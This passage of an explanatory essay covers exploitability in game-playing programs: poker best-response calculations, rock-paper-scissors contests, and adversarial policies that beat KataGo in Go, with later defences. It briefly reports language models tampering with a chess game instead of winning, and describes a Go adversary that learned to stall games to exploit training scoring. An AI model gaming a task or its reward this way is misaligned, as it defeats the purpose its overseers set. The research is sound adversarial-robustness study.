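Neither rule measures exploitability, because a program's worst-case opponent may not have entered the contest. Until 2011, researchers could not calculate exploitability for limit hold'em, because a computer checking three billion of the game's states a second would have needed around ten years.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time for this calculation to about a day on 72 processors. Their method follows the game as a spectator would see it, with the bets and shared cards visible and the private cards hidden. The opponent could hold any of up to 1,326 private hands, and the program has to act without knowing which. The method can therefore calculate once how likely the program is to have reached a given point in the game with each of its own hands, then reuse the answer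 for every hand the opponent might hold. It saves more time by sorting hands by strength and by treating suits as interchangeable where they make no difference. The result is exact, whereas training an opponent gives only a lower bound.

They applied the method to seven entries from the 2010 competition. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. This unit is the same size as the millibets used earlier, so always folding still loses 750. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program.

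| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | 135 | −3 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | 141 | −1 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | – |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean but finished ahead. PULPO was even more exploitable, and it won the bankroll event. It always takes the same action in the same situation, a design that accepts exploitability in exchange for better results against weak opponents. Even the safest program could lose 135 a hand, more than two and a half times the roughly 50 a hand that a strong human professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone could win that much from it without knowing its complete strategy in advance. The other entrants didn't have that knowledge, and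 most of them weren't looking for weaknesses.

The calculation also showed that training past a certain point made these programs slightly more exploitable in real poker. Most teams computed an equilibrium for a simplified version of the game and relied on low exploitability there to mean low exploitability in the full game, which was what they cared about. As the training algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

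Training on deliberately incorrect payoffs could even make a strategy less exploitable. For a 2008 match against humans, the Alberta group had trained some strategies on a game that overpaid the winner, expecting more aggressive play to do better against weak opponents. A strategy trained with a 7% bonus for winning had an exploitability of 227 in the real game, against 235 for one trained on the correct payoffs. Johanson and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the bonus may hide some of the errors introduced by simplifying the game.

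### No-limit programs that did worse than folding

No-limit hold'em was too large for this calculation, so Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a test that needs less computation, called local best response. The tester has access to the program's strategy but not its cards. At the start of each deal, it treats every hand the program could hold as equally likely. It updates those probabilities after each action, so a hand with which the program rarely raises becomes less likely after a raise. It then chooses the action with the highest average payoff, assuming that nobody bets again after the program's immediate reply.

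Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and the tester would win 40% of showdowns. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold half the time, and the tester would win 30% of showdowns against the hands that stay in, betting is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5

so the tester bets. This is a fairly crude way to play, since it looks only one step ahead. But it is legal poker, so whatever it wins on average is a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

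Lisý and Bowling tested Hyperborean's 2013 and 2014 entries and the programs that came second and third in 2016, Slumbot and Act1. With 97.5% confidence, each had an exploitability of more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. They did not test the 2016 winner. In the 2016 contest, every match among the top three had a winning margin of less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that contest, although Act1 did better in Lisý and Bowling's test.

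Some of the losses came from unusual bet sizes, the weakness that professionals had looked for in Claudico. But the tester also won between about 2,600 and 4,000 a hand using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which the programs' strategies almost always covered. Lisý and Bowling blamed the losses more on treating different hands as the same. They checked this with another program, which distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only those four actions. The tester lost 536 a hand to it when restricted to the same four actions, but won 2,403 a hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

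The contest results are still meaningful despite these figures, because Slumbot and Act1 were very good at beating the programs that people submitted. Most of those programs used the same method as these two and probably shared many of their weaknesses. The contest gave no one a reason to build an opponent like the tester, which needs each target's full strategy and isn't designed to rank high.

Later programs reduced the problem in different ways. In 2015, Cepheus essentially solved limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage. In no-limit hold'em, Libratus repaired its strategy overnight to handle unusual bet sizes.

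### Rock-paper-scissors with deliberately weak players

Darse Billings, who helped design the rules of the 2006 poker competition, had already run two programming contests for rock-paper-scissors, or RoShamBo, in 1999 and 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Programs could see every earlier move in the match, but they did not know their opponent's identity and kept no memory between matches.

The field included "dummy bots", which Billings had made easy to exploit. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes 18 of them. One always plays rock, one plays scissors 60% of the time, and one takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others react to the opponent, for example by playing whatever beats its last move or most frequent move. One dummy is designed to balance its use of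 the three moves, and another is designed to exploit that dummy as much as possible.

In the newsgroup thread *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) announced two ways of ranking rock-paper-scissors programs. The round-robin counted the size of each win, so the prize would go to the program best at "detecting and exploiting weaker programs". The other format eliminated the lowest finishers until only the strongest remained, and a narrow win counted as much as a large one. The two closely resemble computer poker's total bankroll and instant runoff formats, respectively.

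Billings did not allow anyone to enter the uniform random player, which he called Random (Optimal). He told contestants they shouldn't want to enter it anyway, because it could not exploit the weaker programs and was bound to finish in the middle. He used "optimal" to mean equilibrium play and "maximal" to mean exploitative play.

Equilibrium play does much worse in this contest than Slumbot's near-equilibrium play did in limit poker, because opponents in rock-paper-scissors can't make mistakes that equilibrium play profits from. Billings (2000) expected that world-class programs in both games would need to exploit perceived patterns. He was right about rock-paper-scissors contests but seems to have been wrong about two-player poker, since Libratus beat professionals without trying to exploit their mistakes.

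### Skill, or luck in the choice of opponents?

Some people in Billings's thread thought the contest could not measure anything. Randolph Jones argued that every non-random program is predictable to some opponent, so the winner would be whichever program happened to suit the field. Billings replied that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones and that the exact make-up of the field would matter little. David desJardins then asked why, in that case, Billings had added weak programs to the field.

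Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor, won in 1999. According to the contest report quoted by Boing Boing (2002), it came first in all 25 runs of the open tournament and in all six sets of a further event, "Best of the Best". Such consistent results rule out lucky random numbers, but they do not answer Jones's objection, because repeating a tournament with the same entrants does not test a program against a different field. The 2000 contest is better evidence. ICGA's *Roshambo*, a page of the International Computer Games Association, lists Iocaine Powder third that year, behind Greenberg and Meminator. Greenberg extended Iocaine Powder's method.

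Egnor's program starts with several simple ways of predicting a move. One counts how often each option has appeared. Others search the match for the last time the recent sequence of moves occurred and look at what came next, using histories of six different lengths. Each predictor yields six strategies, which *Rock paper scissors algorithms* calls metastrategies.

Suppose a predictor forecasts that the opponent will play rock. The obvious reply is paper. An opponent who foresees paper will play scissors, which loses to rock. An opponent who foresees rock will play paper, which loses to scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three levels of second-guessing. Iocaine Powder gets the other three strategies by swapping the players' positions. It uses the predictor to work out what an opponent with the same method would expect, then counters that. It tracks how well each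 strategy would have done so far in the match and plays the most successful one.

This requires no advance knowledge of any opponent. Against the dummy that always plays rock, the frequency count quickly finds the best response. Against a program that reads patterns, a different level of second-guessing may work best. The strategies also include random guessing, as a fallback when nothing else works. The program also won points against entries other than the dummies. In a comment on Slashdot's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* in 2000, Egnor wrote that many of the real entries had been quite predictable too, and that a random player would not have come close to winning.

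Lanctot and colleagues later ran 43 of the programs, including the dummies, against one another. The table shows average net wins in a 1,000-round match and the largest average loss to any program in the collection.

| Program | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Random player | 0 | 1 |
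| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder won a great deal against the other entrants overall and lost almost nothing to any one of them. PhasenBott shows the more familiar trade-off between average winnings and worst loss. It ranks above Biopic on average winnings alone, but below it when the worst loss is subtracted, as Lanctot and colleagues do to get a single score.

The last column understates exploitability, since the worst opponent in a collection of 43 may not be the worst possible. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs separately against each entrant, the average worst loss rose from 316 to 420. Only five of the other programs do worse than Greenberg against every opponent, so Greenberg isn't always the best choice.

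An experiment by Lanctot and colleagues bears on Jones's objection. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network against 33 of the programs and tested it on the ten it had not met, repeating this with 50 different selections. It won about 120 to 130 a match against the unfamiliar programs, compared with 220 for a network trained and tested on the whole collection. So a good part of the skill carried over to new opponents, although these came from the same contests and often used similar tricks. A related system also trained partly against a copy of itself, on the same principle as a restricted Nash response. It averaged 258, and its worst loss was 11.

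Some of the pattern-reading ability came from outside the game. MegaHAL finished third in 1999, and its author, Jason Hutchens, said in Billings's thread that it used exactly the same algorithm as a data compression program. Predicting the next throw is much the same task as predicting the next symbol in a file. It is therefore hard to argue that MegaHAL succeeded only because Billings had added easy opponents.

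### Winning without reading the opponent

The round-robin rule had a loophole that required no illegal moves. Someone could enter two programs, one of which recognised the other and lost to it on purpose. The winner of that match would gain up to 1,000 points without predicting anything. Billings anticipated this and required multiple entries to be independent. If he doubted that they were, he would accept only the last entry or count the match between the two as a draw.

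He also ruled out manipulating the tournament program, altering the arrays that other programs used, and trying to crack the random number generator as "not in the spirit of the competition".

Tim Dierks had submitted a program called Nostradamus that reverse-engineered random(), the function that generated the random numbers. Functions like this calculate each number from an internal state, so anyone who works out the state can predict the numbers that follow. Nostradamus scored 100% against Random (Optimal), a player that has zero exploitability as long as its opponent can see only past moves.

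Billings congratulated Dierks, declared Nostradamus the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class, and kept it out of the official event. He plainly thought the program was clever. He joked that Dierks's technical skill and willingness to cheat would suit a career in the computer games industry.

Nostradamus and Iocaine Powder both won by predicting the next move, using only legal throws. Iocaine Powder based its predictions on the moves in the match, which was the skill Billings had asked for, and it would have gained nothing against a random opponent. Nostradamus exploited a flaw in the environment, much as some language models told to beat a chess program have tampered with the game instead. Billings said he might replace random() with another generator, which would not affect any of the official entries.

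## The Go adversary trained against a frozen KataGo

Billings's contestants had to collect points from a whole field of programs, but the Go programs that Wang and colleagues trained in 2022 and 2023 had to beat only KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They call each of these programs an adversary and KataGo the victim. One adversary won through the scoring rules, and the other won by capturing a large group of stones that KataGo could easily have saved.

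### Capture, life and scoring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, which the opponent cannot fill at the same time. A group that its owner can no longer save is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

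A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the scoring system used here, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second, which is why winning margins end in a half.

Before counting the score, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. If they disagree, they can play on to settle it. Software can't easily reproduce this process, so Go programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo's version makes one exception by removing enemy stones from an area if the surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed on every turn.

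### Training against one opponent

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each next move, along with an estimate of who will win. KataGo can play directly from those probabilities, or it can first search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before a move is called its number of visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network of the time played like a weak professional without search and passed the best humans at around 128 visits. These estimates rely on Elo ratings, which don't account for cycles in who beats whom, such as those the adversaries create.

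KataGo learned by playing against itself. In self-play, a trap that depends on a bad reply doesn't work for long, because the opponent can learn the right reply. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary against a frozen KataGo, a method they call victim-play.

The adversary's network was randomly initialised. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, which ruled out starting from a copy of KataGo's. They also expected a random start to encourage exploration for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just have become a stronger KataGo. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and needed about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position. It learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns too would have led it to imitate KataGo.

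An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent will look for the best reply. The adversary's search also differed in how it handled KataGo's turns: it ran KataGo's network to get its move probabilities and drew a reply from them.

Suppose the adversary can choose between a sound move, which gives it a 5% chance of beating KataGo, and a trap that wins unless KataGo plays the one reply that refutes it. If KataGo's network plays that reply 4% of the time, the trap wins 96% of the time. An ordinary search that found the refutation would value the trap at close to zero and choose the sound move. The adversary's search values the trap at 0.96 and chooses it. The training reward favours the same choice, since it depends only on whether the adversary beats KataGo.

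This search was limited because it treated KataGo as if it played without searching. Wang and colleagues also built a version that ran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This version modelled KataGo much more accurately, but it multiplied the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search, so they could use it only sparingly.

A random network would lose almost every game to a strong KataGo and have almost no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against a series of increasingly strong victims. This was possible because KataGo's developers had released networks from throughout training. The adversary moved on to a later network once it won more than half its games. For the ring-capturing adversary, the curriculum then raised KataGo's visits in steps to 131,072, and from two visits onward the adversary had to win 75% of games before moving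 on. The adversary could also learn from defeats, because KataGo's training method includes side tasks such as predicting who will own each point at the end of the game.

Partway through this training, the adversary was regularly beating KataGo's strongest network without search, a professional-level player, but winning less often than before against one of KataGo's earliest and weakest networks. A Go expert on the team looked at the games and suggested that the early network was spoiling the adversary's trap by accident. To set up the trap at that stage, the adversary gave away most of the board. Once far ahead, the early network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to block the trap.

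### The pass-adversary

The pass-adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy. The adversary secures a corner and scatters some weak stones across the rest of the board, which it otherwise leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win by a wide margin, but it passes. The adversary then passes too, and the game ends with the stones still on the board.

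An invented example shows how they decide the result. Suppose each side has 80 stones on the board. The adversary, playing Black, has used 30 of its stones to enclose 90 empty points in a corner and has scattered the other 50 through White's area. That area has 111 empty points, all connected to stones of both colours, so under Tromp-Taylor rules they count for nobody:

Black: 80 + 90 = 170
White: 80 + 6.5 = 86.5

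Black wins by 83.5 points. Human players would agree that the 50 scattered stones are dead and remove them, which would give White those points and the empty ones around them:

Black: 30 + 90 = 120
White: 80 + 111 + 50 + 6.5 = 247.5

White now wins by 127.5 points. The real games had a similar gap. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo played its last stone, its network predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one pass away from losing by an average of 86 points.

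Many Go players objected that this was a win on a technicality. In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several argued that KataGo had passed correctly under the rules people use, and that Wang and colleagues had scored the game under different ones. One critic pointed to the exception in KataGo's training rules that removes some dead stones automatically, but withdrew the objection after checking the definition. The groups around KataGo's territory were not secure enough for the exception to apply, so KataGo would have lost under its training rules too.

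Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. Perhaps the best evidence that KataGo's passing was a mistake is that a little search corrects it. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to about 15% with its usual model of KataGo. A more accurate model, which takes more compute, raised that to 88%. Even with that model, the adversary won only 8% of games at 16 visits and could not exploit KataGo at all at 32 or more. If KataGo had been playing by human rules, looking further ahead would have given it no reason to stop passing.

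One of the paper's authors agreed in the discussion that the win came through a technicality, but said that KataGo's training had covered it. Another participant replied that training under a rule doesn't guarantee much practice with it. Positions like these may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn from them.

Both descriptions seem right. KataGo made a real error under the rules it was playing by, and the win was legal. But the strategy also exploits the scoring rule. Tromp-Taylor scoring is a substitute for the agreement that human players reach about dead stones, and the strategy wins only when the two produce different results.

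Finding such a strategy also took little ingenuity. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board. Playing White, it won 45% of its games against KataGo without search, usually because of the 6.5 extra points White receives. The trained adversary did much better, winning with either colour and often by more than 50 points.

Wang and colleagues then changed the objective by patching KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside completely safe territory. The pass-adversary lost every game against the patched version. It had already met the original objective of beating KataGo, but according to the project's website, the patch was meant to force the adversary to learn "a more interesting attack".

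### Capturing a ring

Training against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic adversary. This took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but fewer than 2% as many games. Much of this compute went to the later stages, in which KataGo searched heavily before each move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

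The patch did not create the weakness, since the finished adversary won slightly more often against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits (97.3% of games) than against the patched one (95.7%). The table gives the adversary's results against the original when it used 600 visits a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
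| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo examined over 16,000 times as many positions as the adversary, and a single move could take more than an hour on a good home computer. The adversary played only 50 games at this setting, so its true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable against a program far stronger than human players.

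The Go expert on the team analysed one of the adversary's wins. KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have liked its position. At move 20 the adversary began building a square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo took over the centre. From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to help surround the black group around them. Over more than a hundred moves, that group grew into a closed ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary's next move made the capture unavoidable.

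For most of such a game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. Games between the two tended to end with a large margin for whichever side won. In the sample games on the project's website at 10 million visits, the adversary won by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 and 282.5. If it failed to capture the ring, it had very little else on the board.

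More search helps KataGo but does not fully protect it from the adversary. The expert chose ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But that experiment used an early version of the adversary. As it trained against victims that searched more, the adversary learned to set traps in which the decisive mistake came longer before the capture and so was harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues took five lost positions from games at 1 million visits and gave KataGo 1 billion visits to find the right move. It chose a losing move in all five.

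### Why a ring confuses the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, described a likely cause in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning it processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point can receive information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass information from stone to stone.

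Wu suggests that the network in effect passes a running total of liberties from stone to stone. If the total from the east is three and there is one new liberty to the north, the total sent west is four. This works for a group that branches like a tree, because a total that keeps moving outward never returns to a stone it has already passed. In a ring, the total can return to its starting point, and the network can count the same liberties again. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

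Suppose a black ring has four liberties and the white group surrounding it has six. If each side tries to capture the other by filling one liberty per turn, White wins the race even if Black moves first. A network that counts Black's four liberties twice gets eight, evaluates Black as well ahead, and plays elsewhere.

Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they appear constantly and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simpler method of counting would nearly always have been good enough in self-play. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation that the weakness comes from combining a convolutional network with too few examples.

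The explainer's author doubted that this was the full explanation, since KataGo solves other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his account, because the errors appear specifically when there is a large ring. When he edited many of the misjudged positions to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded, the error went away.

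Wang and colleagues did something similar with a position from a real game. They changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This did not change the best move or the safety of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point, but the network's evaluation changed dramatically. They also found a few parts of a late layer whose activity differed sharply between the two positions. These results are strong evidence that the ring causes the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties twice. KataGo's judgement of rings also improved after its developers added such positions to its training, as we would expect if Wu's account is right.

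### The novice's two games

A program that beats KataGo 97% of the time might be a better Go player. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a better player an attack, even if it had been trained with very little compute. Their test for an exploit is non-transitivity, meaning that some third player who loses to KataGo must beat the adversary.

The third player was Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go. According to the *Human games* page of the project's website, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and the pass-adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 on a board with 361 points. KataGo would beat him if he played ordinary Go rather than the ring strategy, which people have since learned to use.

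Because two games are a small sample, Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games there and ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

Wang and colleagues point out an important flaw in these games. The adversary's search predicted that the novice would reply as KataGo's network would, so it looked for traps that work on KataGo even though it was playing someone else. They would not expect an accurate model of a person to help the adversary much, because it did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

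That reply is a conjecture. A wrong model can cost the adversary games. The team's expert examined ten of the adversary's losses to KataGo and found four in which it could have captured the ring, either at once or with correct play on its next turn. In some of them it delayed the capture because its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. A fairer test would train a network to imitate novices and let the adversary use it in its search. Still, the conjecture seems likely to be right. With an accurate model, the adversary could predict that a novice would rescue the ring, but it would then have to win by playing ordinary Go, which its training had given it little incentive to learn.

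### What non-transitivity leaves open

The test gives good evidence that beating KataGo did not require general strength, but it cannot show whether finding the strategy took ingenuity. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper beats an opponent who plays rock half the time, that opponent beats someone who always plays scissors, and the scissors player beats the paper player. Always playing paper therefore passes the test for an exploit, just as the cyclic adversary does, even though the strategy is easy to work out.

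The test also doesn't measure how narrow a strategy is. A program that beat KataGo and every human except one top professional would be part of a cycle too, and few people would call it a bad Go player. This result is striking because the third player in the cycle was a novice.

There are better reasons to think the ring strategy was hard to find. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-written strategies against the patched KataGo, and none worked well, including the random edge player that had done well against the unpatched program. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited this weakness, and they learned of it themselves only after training the adversary. The strategy is also not a memorised sequence of moves, since the team's Go expert learned it from the game records and used it without a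 computer's help.

The adversary's own play is less impressive. It missed captures that would have won games, and giving it more than 600 visits did not improve its results. Much of the ingenuity seems to lie in the training procedure, which people designed and then redesigned when it produced the passing trick. But the adversary learned to build rings on its own over about a million games, and the people training it had to study its play to understand the strategy.

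Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a superhuman program could have serious weaknesses, so the defeats by a novice supported their conclusion. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion said textbooks already taught that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. Wang and colleagues replied that most of the machine learning experts they asked beforehand had expected the attack to fail.

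### A learned best response to AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for Go, chess and shogi. Their learned best response also used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies during search. When they trained it directly against AlphaZero at 800 simulations (comparable to visits) per move, it won about 20% of games. A curriculum that started at one simulation and rose in steps to 800 raised its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph differently, as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations.

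The replica was private and had never played a person, so its strength is uncertain. Wang and colleagues made several comparisons with other programs, and their estimates ranged from roughly the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human. KataGo at 10 million visits was a much stronger victim.

Timbers and colleagues also measured something different, a lower bound on exploitability. Any win counts toward that bound, whether it comes from a blind spot or from better overall play, so they did not need their program to lose to a novice.

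A best response trained without the curriculum against a second version of AlphaZero, which had learned to evaluate positions slightly differently, won about 40% of games. That was twice the rate achieved against the standard version. Yet the standard version won only about 23% of its games against the second one, so choosing between them by head-to-head play would have favored the version that was easier to exploit.

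## What happened when the Go victim was changed or retrained

The ring-capturing adversary trained against a single frozen program, so its 97% win rate might depend on a quirk of that program's network. Researchers have checked this by running the adversary against programs it had not trained against, and by training new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had been trained to defend rings.

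### Opponents the adversary had never met

Wang and colleagues played the adversary, without further training, against two other self-play programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched heavily, and a weaker version of ELF OpenGo with the same amount of search had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

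Even a 6% win rate means that Leela Zero must share at least part of KataGo's weakness, because this adversary loses to novices. If it could beat Leela Zero by ordinary play once in a thousand games, which is a generous assumption, its chance of winning eight or more games out of 132 would be less than two in a trillion.

The low rate probably also understates that weakness. During its search, the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it repeatedly mispredicted those of Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. People who have learned the strategy don't depend on those predictions, and they have beaten both programs with it. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Sai and two closed-source programs, Golaxy and FineArt, are also vulnerable to ring captures.

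Among KataGo's earlier networks, the adversary did well against one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but badly against the much earlier one that had accidentally spoiled its trap. The passing trick became narrower as training went on. By the end, the pass-adversary was winning nearly every game against the newest network without search, but only about 22% of games against the quarter-way network. The quarter-way network was weaker, so in a transitive game it would have been the easier opponent.

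### A few ring positions in KataGo's training

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a ring capture was under way. They hoped to teach the network about rings without weakening its normal play.

The old adversary's results declined steadily. It won every game against the 2022 network when KataGo played without search. Against a network from May 2023, it won about 6% of games when KataGo played without search, and none of 50 when KataGo used 32 visits.

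Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, this time against the retrained networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. Each percentage point of win rate took more compute than it had the first time, so training on ring positions had made KataGo harder to beat but had not removed the weakness.

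### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting a Go program. The first was KataGo's own method of training on set positions, which by then had been running for more than a year. The second alternated between training the victim and training the adversary. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other point within a single layer.

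The researchers tested each defence by freezing the defended program and training new adversaries against it. The table shows how those adversaries did, using 600 visits a move. The last column gives the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. An attacker who trained an exact copy of the victim would use 100% of that compute and win half the games.

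| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
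| After nine rounds | Ninth-round ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the vision transformer had relatively little training, not because the attack was unusually expensive.

### Training on set positions

After KataGo trained on ring positions, the original adversary no longer won any games against it. Tseng and colleagues report that training the adversary further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, although the rate was lower when KataGo searched more. At 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as much search as it needed to play at a superhuman level, the December 2023 network still lost 27% of its games.

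They also found a new weakness that didn't involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. Go's superko rule, which prevents endless loops, forbids this recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

Offering the stones is a strange mistake. It would have gained KataGo nothing even without the superko rule, and KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. A human player would not offer them. A plausible cause is that similar shapes are harmless in most ordinary games, where the superko rule rarely matters.

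While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues had to deal with a flaw in their objective. They stopped training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights, in which the players take turns recapturing, and many games reached the limit. This could have let it win games that it would have lost if play had continued.

The researchers responded by counting every unfinished game as a loss, with a reward of −1. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%, but stalling may still have been advantageous, because an ordinary loss could score as low as −1.35 if KataGo controlled the whole board. The stalling stopped when they lowered the reward for an unfinished game to −1.6. Unlike the gift attack, which wins real games against KataGo, stalling exploited the way the training games were scored.

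In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. The new adversary captured larger, more oblong rings and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when training stopped. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at the same number of visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network.

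### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, Tseng and colleagues first trained the victim, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it. They hoped the adversary would eventually run out of new attacks.

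The victim made lasting progress. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and those from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against these weak players. The ninth-round adversary beat the final victim in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

All the adversaries captured rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against any of the attacks by capturing the group inside the ring before losing the ring. But the victim had to learn the variations more or less separately.

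Tseng and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. They trained a new adversary from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned to capture rings. The new adversary learned to capture them too. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, shows it first encouraging the victim to make bamboo joints, a normally efficient way of connecting stones, which then become part of a large ring. The new adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did help when combined with enough search.

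The defence also seems to have weakened the program's general play somewhat. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original KataGo network beat the final retrained victim in 66% of games. This creates another cycle, this time without a human novice: the original adversary beats the original KataGo, which beats the retrained victim, which beats the original adversary.

### Changing the network

David Wu had blamed the ring errors partly on convolution. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer from scratch through self-play. They estimate that, at 32,768 visits, it played as well as the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

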